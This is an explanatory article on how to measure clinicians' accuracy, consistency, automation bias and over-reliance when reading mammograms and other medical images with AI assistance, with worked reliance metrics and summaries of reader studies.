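# Measuring clinician reader consistency and over-reliance on AI assistance

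## What accuracy, consistency and over-reliance mean

Radiologists and other clinicians who interpret medical images now often work with the output of an AI system. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Developers usually test how well the software performs by itself. But clinicians still make most of the decisions, so a hospital that has installed the software needs to know how it affects them. It may make their decisions better, worse or merely different. Accuracy, consistency and over-reliance are separate quantities, and each needs its own measurement.

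Most of the evidence comes from mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. Screening programmes read very large numbers of mammograms and eventually learn which women had cancer. How far the findings apply to other imaging is often uncertain. For example, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, found no experiment that had shown sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

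### A reading session and the ways AI enters it

A reader is a clinician who interprets images and records a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German screening programme, in which each woman has four mammograms, two views of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist finds the case suspicious, they both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme recalled about 42, biopsied about 10 and found cancer in about 6. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

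The simplest way to add AI is to show its output during the reading, as marks on the image or a score beside it. Radiologists call this concurrent reading. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, contrasts it with second-reader use, in which the output appears only after the radiologist has read the scan. The German programme's "safety net" was a form of second-reader use. When a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

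Whether the reader sees the AI output before or after making a first decision matters a good deal for measurement. If an alert comes after the first decision, the reader makes two recorded decisions on the same case, and the difference between them shows the output's effect. The first decision is not quite the same as reading without AI, though, because a reader who knows that an AI check will follow may take less care. Concurrent reading produces only one decision, so measuring the output's effect requires a comparison from another source.

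AI can also act as one of two independent readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that this was the most common arrangement. The software replaces one radiologist, and a human arbitrates when the software and the other radiologist disagree. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the UK's GEMINI study, which kept both human readers and added the software as an extra one. Neither human reader could see the software's result. A panel of senior readers looked at the regions the software had marked only if the two readers had decided against recall and the software had recommended it. In this design the software can influence human judgement only at the panel, so any over-reliance would occur there.

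Finally, AI can sort cases before anyone reads them. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists could see the software's marks on examinations that scored 8 or higher. In other schemes that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software classified the lowest-risk examinations as normal and no human read them. Sorting can also influence the reader directly. The German software put a "normal" tag, visible in the worklist, on 59% of examinations in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified ones. The tagged examinations were presumably easier, so the times don't show whether the tag made anyone careless.

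### Scoring a reader against the truth

Researchers score a reader's accuracy against a reference standard, the evidence they treat as the truth about each case. This is typically a biopsy to confirm cancer and a period of follow-up to confirm its absence. The choice of standard affects the measured accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study in England's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months and found that the first human reader had detected 43.7% of the cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that ordinary double reading detected 73.8% in MASAI. Part of the gap arises because two readers find more cancers than one, but longer follow-up also adds cancers that surfaced late. These all count as misses, although no reader could have seen some of them on the original images.

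The basic measures come from a table of four counts. Suppose a reader has read 10,000 screening examinations (the figures are invented, though not far from real ones):

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader recalls | 48 | 300 | 348 |
| Reader does not recall | 12 | 9,640 | 9,652 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease, here 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal, 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls normal, 9,640 of 9,940, or 97%. The percentage of correct decisions is nearly useless here because this reader gets 96.9% right, while a reader who called every case normal would get 99.4%.

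Prevalence also changes the probability that a recalled case is cancer. In the table, 48 of 348 recalls are cancers, about 14%. If the same reader had a test set of 30 cancers and 30 normal cases, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, about 24 of 25 recalls would be cancers. There is reason to doubt, though, that sensitivity stays the same when disease becomes rare.

Now suppose the reader recalls cases more readily, and finds 51 of the 60 cancers but makes 497 false recalls. Sensitivity has risen to 85% and specificity has fallen to 95%. The reader has moved to a new operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that results from how readily the reader calls a case abnormal. The change may or may not be worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the reader has become better at telling cases with cancer from cases without it.

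To distinguish better discrimination from a change of operating point, researchers ask readers for a graded suspicion score and compute sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disease-free one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. Better discrimination raises the curve, while a change of operating point only moves the reader along it.

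*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises a prostate MRI study with 61 readers and 360 examinations that shows the second pattern. With AI assistance, the readers' AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. At one fixed cut-off, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Because both rose, the readers had not simply called more examinations suspicious.

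### Four quantities that can move separately

Accuracy is how closely a reader's answers match the truth. Consistency is how closely answers agree with each other, so measuring it requires no reference standard. Intra-reader agreement is how often one reader gives the same answer to the same case on two occasions, and inter-reader agreement is how often different readers give the same answer to the same case. Researchers often report either as kappa, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. Over-reliance means settling on a wrong answer because the AI gave it. Loss of unaided skill is a decline in how well a reader performs without seeing AI output.

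A reader who judges 100 cases twice and gets 90 right each time will agree with themselves on all 100 if they repeat the same ten errors, but on only 80 if the second ten errors are on different cases. Accuracy is 90% either way. Something like this may have happened in a British trial of older detection software, which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) re-analysed in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Average sensitivity and specificity were no different with the software, yet the same reader made a different decision on the same case about 28% of the time. Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out ordinary random variation, since experts change their minds between readings.

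Over-reliance can also go unnoticed when accuracy is steady. A reader who scores 90 of 100 without AI might, with it, correct six old errors and make six new ones by following wrong output. The score is still 90, but six of the ten misread patients are different. Skill can also decline while accuracy with AI stays the same. A reader who scores 92 with AI in both years may have dropped from 90 to 84 without it. Sánchez found only one direct study of such a loss, in colonoscopy, and it reported a decline.

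A reader can be perfectly consistent and still over-rely on AI or lose skill. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 cases that a reader would get right unaided. In spring, the reader follows the AI on five of them, and on the same five at a repeat reading. In autumn, the reader follows it on twelve, and on the same twelve at a repeat reading. Over-reliance has more than doubled, but intra-reader agreement is perfect in both seasons. Similarly, a reader who found 17 of 20 cancers unaided last year may find 13 this year and miss the same seven at every repeat reading. A reader can also over-rely on AI without losing skill. For example, someone may start following a new product's wrong marks in the first week and still find 17 of 20 cancers whenever it is switched off.

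Higher agreement between readers can be a bad sign. The reader in the table misses 12 cancers. A second reader of equal ability, whose misses were independent of the first reader's, would miss only two or three of those 12, and catching the rest is much of the point of double reading. If both readers defer to the same software, they will agree more often, partly because they will miss the same cancers.

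### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

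The students with the aid had been warned that it could be wrong, and they knew that the instruments were always right. On average they even underrated the aid, guessing that it was correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor guide to their behavior. The aid also helped overall, as students with it averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

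Skitka called it an omission error when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it, and a commission error when a person follows the aid's directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A reader of images makes an omission error by missing what the AI missed, and a commission error by accepting what the AI wrongly flagged. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that both misses and false alarms increase when mammogram detection software fails.

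The concept entered radiology through computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked possible abnormalities. Engineers defined by hand the shapes, sizes and textures that CAD looked for, whereas current systems learn such features from data (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues reported automation bias with CAD and believed they were the first to do so. They gave 20 readers 60 cases, which included an unusual number of cancers that the software had missed. When the software had marked nothing on the images of a cancer case, only 21% of the readers' decisions were correct.

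That figure alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the software may have missed those cancers for the same reason that people do. Nineteen other readers therefore read the same cases without CAD, and got 46% right. The comparison suggests that perhaps 25 percentage points of the failure came from the absence of CAD marks. This estimate is shaky because the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random. The CAD group also did worse on correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%) and somewhat better on normal cases, though neither overall difference was statistically significant. A more cautious operating point in one group could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how much wider the gap was on the unmarked cancers.

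A cleaner example of readers accepting a false flag comes from MR angiography, which images blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 cases with and without AI. In cases where the software flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the flag and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times either way. With so few readers, the results only suggest that experience protects against this error.

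Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting AI output that was right and would have fixed the reader's mistake. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. Many of those rejections were surely sensible, since even most of the alerts they accepted did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how many of the rejected alerts marked cancers. A reader's rate of agreement with the software has the same weakness. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to a colleague who accepted 99 of 100 outputs from a system that was only 95% accurate. If exactly five of those 100 outputs were wrong, the colleague accepted at least four of them. But a reader who accepts 95 may have rejected the five wrong outputs or five right ones.

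Writers use these terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing studies. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automation", which covers both kinds of error, whereas Knowable Magazine uses "automation complacency" only for trusting the software when it misses something. It is safer to use "automation bias" for the tendency, which nobody observes directly, and "over-reliance" for the behaviour that researchers can count.

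### Which question, and which procedure

A hospital that compares its cancer detection rate before and after installing AI is measuring accuracy. Even a careful comparison will not show whether readers follow wrong AI output, because gains on other cases can offset those losses. Researchers need to choose their question before designing the study, because it determines which cases the readers see, whether they see the AI output, and what they must record.

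| Question | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Do readers decide more accurately with AI than without it? | Have readers judge the same cases both ways, or withhold the AI output at random in real work |
| Do readers follow the AI when it is wrong? | Show them cases on which the output contradicts the reference standard, and compare with unaided readings |
| Do they perform in daily work as they do in a test? | Place cases with known answers in the working queue without telling readers which they are |
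| Has their unaided skill declined? | Give them scheduled test sets without AI output, at intervals |
| Does a reader repeat their own answers, and do colleagues agree? | Give the same case to one reader twice, after a gap long enough for memory to fade, and to several readers once |
| Has any of this changed since the last measurement? | Repeat the same measurement under the same conditions, test the difference, and set an alarm limit in advance |

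## Scoring reliance from a reader's decisions

A reader's rate of agreement with an AI system doesn't show which outputs the reader rejected. It also counts cases in which the output made no difference, such as when the software rates a mammogram normal and the radiologist would have called it normal anyway. Most screening examinations are normal, and most software rates most of them correctly, so even a reader who never looked at the output would usually agree with it.

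Measuring reliance therefore requires some evidence of what the reader would have decided without the AI. This matters for fairness as well as statistics. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish a physician who abandons a right answer because of the AI from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

### The two-step record

The most direct way to learn what a reader would have decided without AI is to record a first decision before showing the AI output and a final decision afterward. Psychologists who study how people use advice have long used this method. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which recorded decisions this way. However, 20 of the 22 tested novices, so most experience with these measures does not come from clinicians.

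In a yes/no task, the first decision, the AI output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes. The last column of this table shows 200 decisions by an invented reader.

| First decision | AI output | Final decision | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | Right | AI confirmed a right answer | 130 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Reader dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 0 |
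| Right | Wrong | Right | Reader kept a right answer against wrong output | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right output corrected the reader | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Reader dropped a wrong answer that the AI shared | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | AI confirmed a wrong answer | 10 |

The reader's final decision matches the AI output in 178 of the 200 cases, or 89%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction. But the reader had already given the same answer before seeing the output in 140 of those cases, so a reader who ignored the output would have scored 70%. The switch fraction is more informative because it counts only the 60 cases where the first decision and the output disagreed. The reader switched to the AI's answer in 38 of them (63%), though this doesn't show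 whether the switches were correct.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the reader's first decision already matches the AI's output. If the final decision matches too, it is impossible to tell whether the reader relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The two outcomes in which the reader drops the shared answer are still worth recording. The AI is unlikely to have caused the change, so they give a rough estimate of how often readers change their minds on their own. The estimate is probably low, because people have less reason to reconsider an answer that the AI has just confirmed.

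Studies name the outcomes differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists three naming schemes side by side. In one of them, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person's first answer was wrong and correct AI output led them to the right one, which most people would call a success.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues score the disagreements with two proportions:

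Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the reader corrected after right AI output ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right AI output

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the reader kept after wrong AI output ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong AI output

The over-reliance rate is one minus relative self-reliance, and the under-reliance rate is one minus relative AI reliance.

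In 40 cases, the invented reader's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The reader switched in 30 of them, so relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In another 20 cases, the reader's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The reader kept the answer in 12 of them, so relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60, and the over-reliance rate is 40%. Despite this over-reliance, the reader benefited from the AI overall. Its output led to 30 corrections and 8 new errors, a net gain of 22 correct decisions, which raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from 75% to 86%.

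Whether the reader benefits also depends on the AI. Suppose the two counts were reversed, with 20 chances to gain from right output and 40 to lose from wrong output. With the same two proportions, the reader would correct 15 errors and make 16 new ones. A hospital should therefore remeasure the net effect after a software update, even if it believes its readers have not changed.

A report needs to give both proportions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, adding explanations in ordinary language raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations seem to have made people follow the advice somewhat more often, with no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from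 wrong.

The proportions can also be very imprecise. The invented reader had only 20 chances to over-rely, so the 95% confidence interval for the 40% runs from about 22% to 61%, even if the decisions are independent. Comparing readers is also difficult, because each reader's first answers determine which cases count. A stronger reader makes fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and those mistakes may be harder to recognise.

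Many studies define over-reliance more loosely, counting every final decision that matches wrong AI output. By that definition, the invented reader over-relied in 18 of the 30 cases where the AI was wrong (60%), although in 10 of those 18 the reader had made the same mistake before seeing the output. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies used this looser definition, ten used the definition from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third.

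### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements (67%), and the invented reader followed it in 38 (63%), so the reader followed it about as often as it was right. But the reader often followed it in the wrong cases, which is why the over-reliance rate was 40%. That rate doesn't mean the reader should follow the AI less often overall.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define reliance as the probability that a person's final answer follows the AI's when the AI's answer differs from the person's first answer. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, but can only choose between those two answers. Following the AI more often than this ideal is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

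The calculation for the invented reader, with one point for each correct decision, goes like this:

1. Find the better of two fixed policies. Always keeping the first answer scores 150, and always following the AI scores 170, so the baseline is 170.
2. Find the best score possible from choosing between the two answers. If the images contained enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would score 190. Combining the reader and the AI could therefore add at most 20 points.
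3. Find the best score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the reader did, in 38 disagreements. This person would follow it in 38 of the 40 cases where it was right, reject it in the other two and in all 20 where it was wrong, and score 188.
4. Compare these scores with the reader's 172. The loss from following the AI at the wrong rate is (190 − 188)/20, or 10% of the possible gain. The loss from choosing the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is (188 − 172)/20, or 80%. The reader achieved the remaining 10%.

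On this measure the reader slightly under-relies on the AI, despite an over-reliance rate of 40% on the earlier one. The two results are consistent because the 40% covers only cases where the AI's output is wrong. It is the reader's chance of abandoning a right answer in those cases, whereas the new measure shows whether the reader follows the AI too often overall.

The result depends heavily on step 2, though. If the images gave no clue about which answer was right, a reader would do best to follow the AI in all 60 disagreements, and one who followed it in 63% would be under-relying badly. The truth is presumably in between. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every case as if someone could have known the answer, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data not used for the grouping. A hospital with a few readers and a few hundred cases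 would probably get limits too far apart to be much use.

Still, the distinction changes what one would do about a bad result. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Participants followed the advice more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Such people would gain more from knowing what kinds of questions the AI gets wrong than from being told to trust it less.

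The same calculation can penalize a missed cancer more than a false recall, whereas relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count all errors equally unless researchers split them by type. However, the calculation assumes the final decision is a choice between two answers, and readers can incur discrimination loss by misjudging either the AI's ability or their own.

### An application to knee X-rays

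Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, applied the two-step record to medical images, although their readers were 51 Hungarian high-school students. The students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with a classifier's help and once without. The two sessions were 28 days apart, in randomised order. In the AI session, each student recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating, saw the classifier's answer, its confidence and a heatmap, and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on 15 of the 50.

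Scored against the labels in the public image collection, students were 60.4% accurate without AI and 65.3% with it. The study sorted all the AI-session decisions into four categories:

| Classifier | Student's final decision | Category | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Agrees | Appropriate reliance | 50.9% |
| Right | Disagrees | Unwarranted skepticism | 19.1% |
| Wrong | Agrees | Over-reliance | 15.6% |
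| Wrong | Disagrees | Appropriate skepticism | 14.4% |

These categories depend only on the final decision, so they can overstate over-reliance. The classifier was wrong in 30% of the decisions, and students ended up agreeing with it in about half of those (15.6/30, or 52%). The 15.6% amounts to about 400 of the 2,550 decisions, but students changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times in the whole session. In at least 85% of the "over-reliance" decisions, then, the student had already given the classifier's wrong answer before seeing it.

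The figures also give a rough estimate of the two proportions if we assume that students changed their answers only to match the classifier. They changed from wrong to right 184 times. Relative AI reliance is then about 27%, and the over-reliance rate about 14%. The students' main failing was therefore ignoring good advice, which is not apparent from the 52% figure.

The study was mainly about the reference standard. A radiologist and two radiology residents graded the same images independently and then settled their disagreements. They graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate, between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27 images, scored against the panel's grades, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, and there was no statistically significant gain in the primary analysis. The over-reliance share fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers removed the indeterminate images,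 and to 7.8% when they also used the panel's grades.

The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the original labels, since its members agreed only slightly with each other before their discussion (kappa was 0.181 on the full grading scale). But half of the students' apparent over-reliance disappeared when the researchers scored the same decisions differently. All the proportions in this section depend on knowing when the AI was wrong, which is uncertain in borderline cases.

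### What the first decision costs

The two-step record takes time because the reader must record an answer before seeing the AI output and another after it, for every case. That may be acceptable in a test of 50 images, but it is a serious burden across a working week of several hundred.

Committing to a first answer may also change how readers respond to the AI. They might look more carefully because they have to decide for themselves, or they might defend an answer simply because they have recorded it. In either case, a two-step test could underestimate how much readers over-rely on the AI when its output is on the screen from the start.

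Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction with the question, while the other made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data, they found that people who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Reading first may therefore be worth considering as a remedy for over-reliance, but a two-step test may not measure ordinary concurrent reading, where the AI's output is visible from the start.

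The AI can also influence a reader's first answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with an AI tool. They noticed that repeated exposure to the tool's advice could shift the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next case. If a reader gradually starts to answer as the software does, the two-step record will show fewer disagreements and may not reveal the change.

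A separate session without AI can be used to check whether the procedure affects first answers. In the knee study, first answers in the AI session were as accurate as answers in the session without AI (60.4% in both), so the procedure apparently did not change the accuracy of the students' first answers. This check cannot show whether committing to an answer affected what the students did after seeing the AI output.

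Another option is to collect the first decision weeks before the AI-assisted one. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later, they read them again with AI output and their own earlier answers in view. They changed their assessment in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). But no group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may have come from the second reading alone.

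### When only final decisions exist

Many studies and almost all working systems record only the final decision. It is still possible to estimate over-reliance if comparable readers have judged the same AI-wrong cases unaided:

Extra error from wrong output = error rate on AI-wrong cases with AI − unaided error rate on the same cases

In the 30 cases where the AI was wrong, the invented reader made 18 errors with AI (60%) and would have made 10 without it (33%), a difference of 27 percentage points. This is lower than the 40% over-reliance rate because its denominator includes the 10 cases that the reader would have got wrong anyway. Dividing the difference by the reader's unaided accuracy on all 30 cases (27/67) gives the 40% rate, provided that readers don't also correct some of the mistakes they share with the AI.

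The cases must be the same because images that mislead the software are often hard for people too. Alberdi and colleagues compared readers with and without CAD in this way. Accuracy was 46% without CAD and 25 percentage points lower with it. Dividing the gap by the unaided accuracy suggests that, if the two groups were comparable, the missing marks led readers to make the wrong decision in over half of the cases they would otherwise have got right.

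This method gives only a net figure. If wrong output misleads readers in eight cases but prompts them to look again and correct three other errors, the difference is five extra errors. The method also cannot identify the patients whose diagnoses changed. It suits experiments that compare groups or sessions, including those where researchers deliberately show radiologists wrong output on mammograms.

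### Graded answers

Readers often give a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no, and may move only part of the way towards the AI. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

Weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI score − first score)

Suppose a reader first gives a suspicion score of 30 out of 100, the AI gives 80, and the reader's final score is 60. The reader moved 30 of the 50 points toward the AI's score, so the weight of advice is 30/50, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the reader kept the first score, and 1 means the reader adopted the AI's score.

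Weight of advice is undefined when the reader and the AI start with the same score, and erratic when their starting scores are close. A reader who goes from 50 to 56 when the AI's score is 52 has a weight of advice of 3. The same average of 0.5 might describe a reader who always moves halfway to the AI's score or one who adopts half of the AI's scores completely and ignores the rest. Most importantly, the measure does not account for whether the advice was right, so researchers need to calculate it separately for right and wrong output. They also need to record whether the reader's score crossed the threshold for recall, since a shift from 30 to 60 may or may not change what happens to the patient.

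Sometimes the reader and the AI use different scales. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, with categories from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suspicious). The software gave four levels, from no findings to high suspicion. Calculating weight of advice would require converting one scale to the other. The researchers instead checked whether each change moved the resident closer to the category that two experts had agreed on. This shows whether the changes were improvements by the experts' standard, but a resident could move closer to the experts' category without moving closer to the AI's rating.

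Recording confidence picks up some effects that categories miss. The category or the resident's confidence changed in 24.3% of readings, so only confidence changed in about 15%. The study also asked residents why they made each change. They could say that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, or that they trusted it over their own judgement. This is useful because only the second reason clearly describes deference, although people may not always know or admit why they changed their minds.

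### Reading times, eye movements and questionnaires

Trust questionnaires are easy to administer, but they measure an attitude rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, not only because they trust it. A radiologist with a long list of cases might accept output that they don't especially trust.

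The evidence suggests that people's reported trust in or reliance on AI is at best moderately connected to how they use its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which explains about 18% of the variation. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw explanations of the AI's advice had a relative AI reliance of 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for those who saw only the advice. The two groups' average trust scores were almost the same, 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a hospital that tracked only trust would miss a difference like this.

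Short reading times may reflect easy cases rather than reliance, as with the German examinations that the software tagged as normal. In the knee study, students spent under three seconds on 19% of their decisions in the session without AI, and these decisions were disproportionately on easy images. To learn about reliance from reading times, researchers would need to compare times for the same or similar cases with and without the AI output.

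Eye tracking can show whether a reader looked at an abnormality that the AI failed to mark. A reader who never looked at it may have stopped searching early because of the AI, but might also have missed it unaided. If the reader did look, eye tracking can't show whether they failed to recognise the abnormality or recognised it and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

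## Testing readers with AI output known to be wrong

A reader can over-rely on an AI system only when its output is wrong, which is uncommon in ordinary work. If a product were wrong on 5% of examinations, researchers would need 600 examinations to collect 30 errors. In screening, they might also have to wait years for follow-up to reveal the cancers the product had missed. Researchers therefore assemble test sets in which the AI output is wrong far more often than in a clinic.

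Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories presented as an AI product's suggestions. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with a commercial AI product. In an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms under three conditions (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*, 2026). Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, 2024) used 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The small MR angiography study of brain aneurysms mentioned earlier used the same general method.

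| Experiment | Readers | Cases | Wrong AI output | Reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 50 | 12, invented | None |
| Milan experiment | 6 | 200 | 60 altered by the researchers | Always first |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 60 | 28, the software's own errors | Always first |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 | 758 | 133, the software's own errors | Always first |
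| Aneurysm study | 9 | 20 | 10 with false alarms, the software's own | First for half the cases |

### Real errors or invented ones

Researchers can look for cases on which a real product failed, or write the wrong output themselves. Real errors are the kind that readers will meet at work, but the images on which they occurred may be hard for people too, so researchers also need unaided readings of those images.

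With invented output, researchers can choose at random which cases get wrong advice. They can also show half the readers the right output on a case and the other half the wrong output, so that the case's difficulty affects both groups equally. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind outside imaging. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions on three of the cases for one randomly chosen group, and that group reasoned less accurately. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

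Invented AI output can be unrealistic because software doesn't fail at random. The Milan researchers kept their errors plausible by moving the AI's recommendation up or down by one BI-RADS category. This produces an error only if the original recommendation was right, so anyone copying the method should check each altered output against the reference standard. The errors also differ in importance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents, groups categories 4 and 5 as malignant and treats 3 as intermediate. By that grouping, following a shift from 3 to 4 changes what happens to the patient, whereas following one from 4 to 5 changes little.

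Whether real AI output counts as wrong depends on the score threshold. Taib and colleagues, in a British experiment, displayed every region that the software scored at 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of their normal mammograms, on which the software had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in a Swedish experiment, used software from the same company but counted an examination as positive only from a score of 40. The same output would be a false alarm in the British experiment and a correct negative in the Swedish one. Six of the ten British readers marked something for recall on that mammogram without AI, and two did with it. The readers may well have taken a score of 35 as reassurance.

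### How often the AI is wrong, and what readers see first

A high share of wrong output gives more information per hour of reading, but it may also teach readers to distrust the AI. In the aneurysm study, half the cases contained a false alarm, and the researchers thought such distrust could have made them underestimate automation bias. Clinical users instead see long runs of correct output between errors.

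Some researchers first show readers correct output from the AI. Dratsch and colleagues showed ten correct suggestions before the 40 test cases, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. In the aneurysm study, readers first saw five examples of correct findings, and then had to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Both procedures encourage trust, so the studies probably measure how readers behave when they are most inclined to follow the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues' readers were experienced with mammograms but had used AI support very little.

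A hospital testing its own readers should make the AI's performance in the opening run of cases resemble what those readers are used to. It should analyze separately the first one or two wrong outputs each reader sees, because those are the only errors readers meet with their trust intact. It should also vary the position of the wrong outputs from reader to reader. In a fixed sequence, early and late errors are always different cases, so any loss of trust is hard to separate from case difficulty. Readers also speed up during a test, and RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that reading times fell over the course of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

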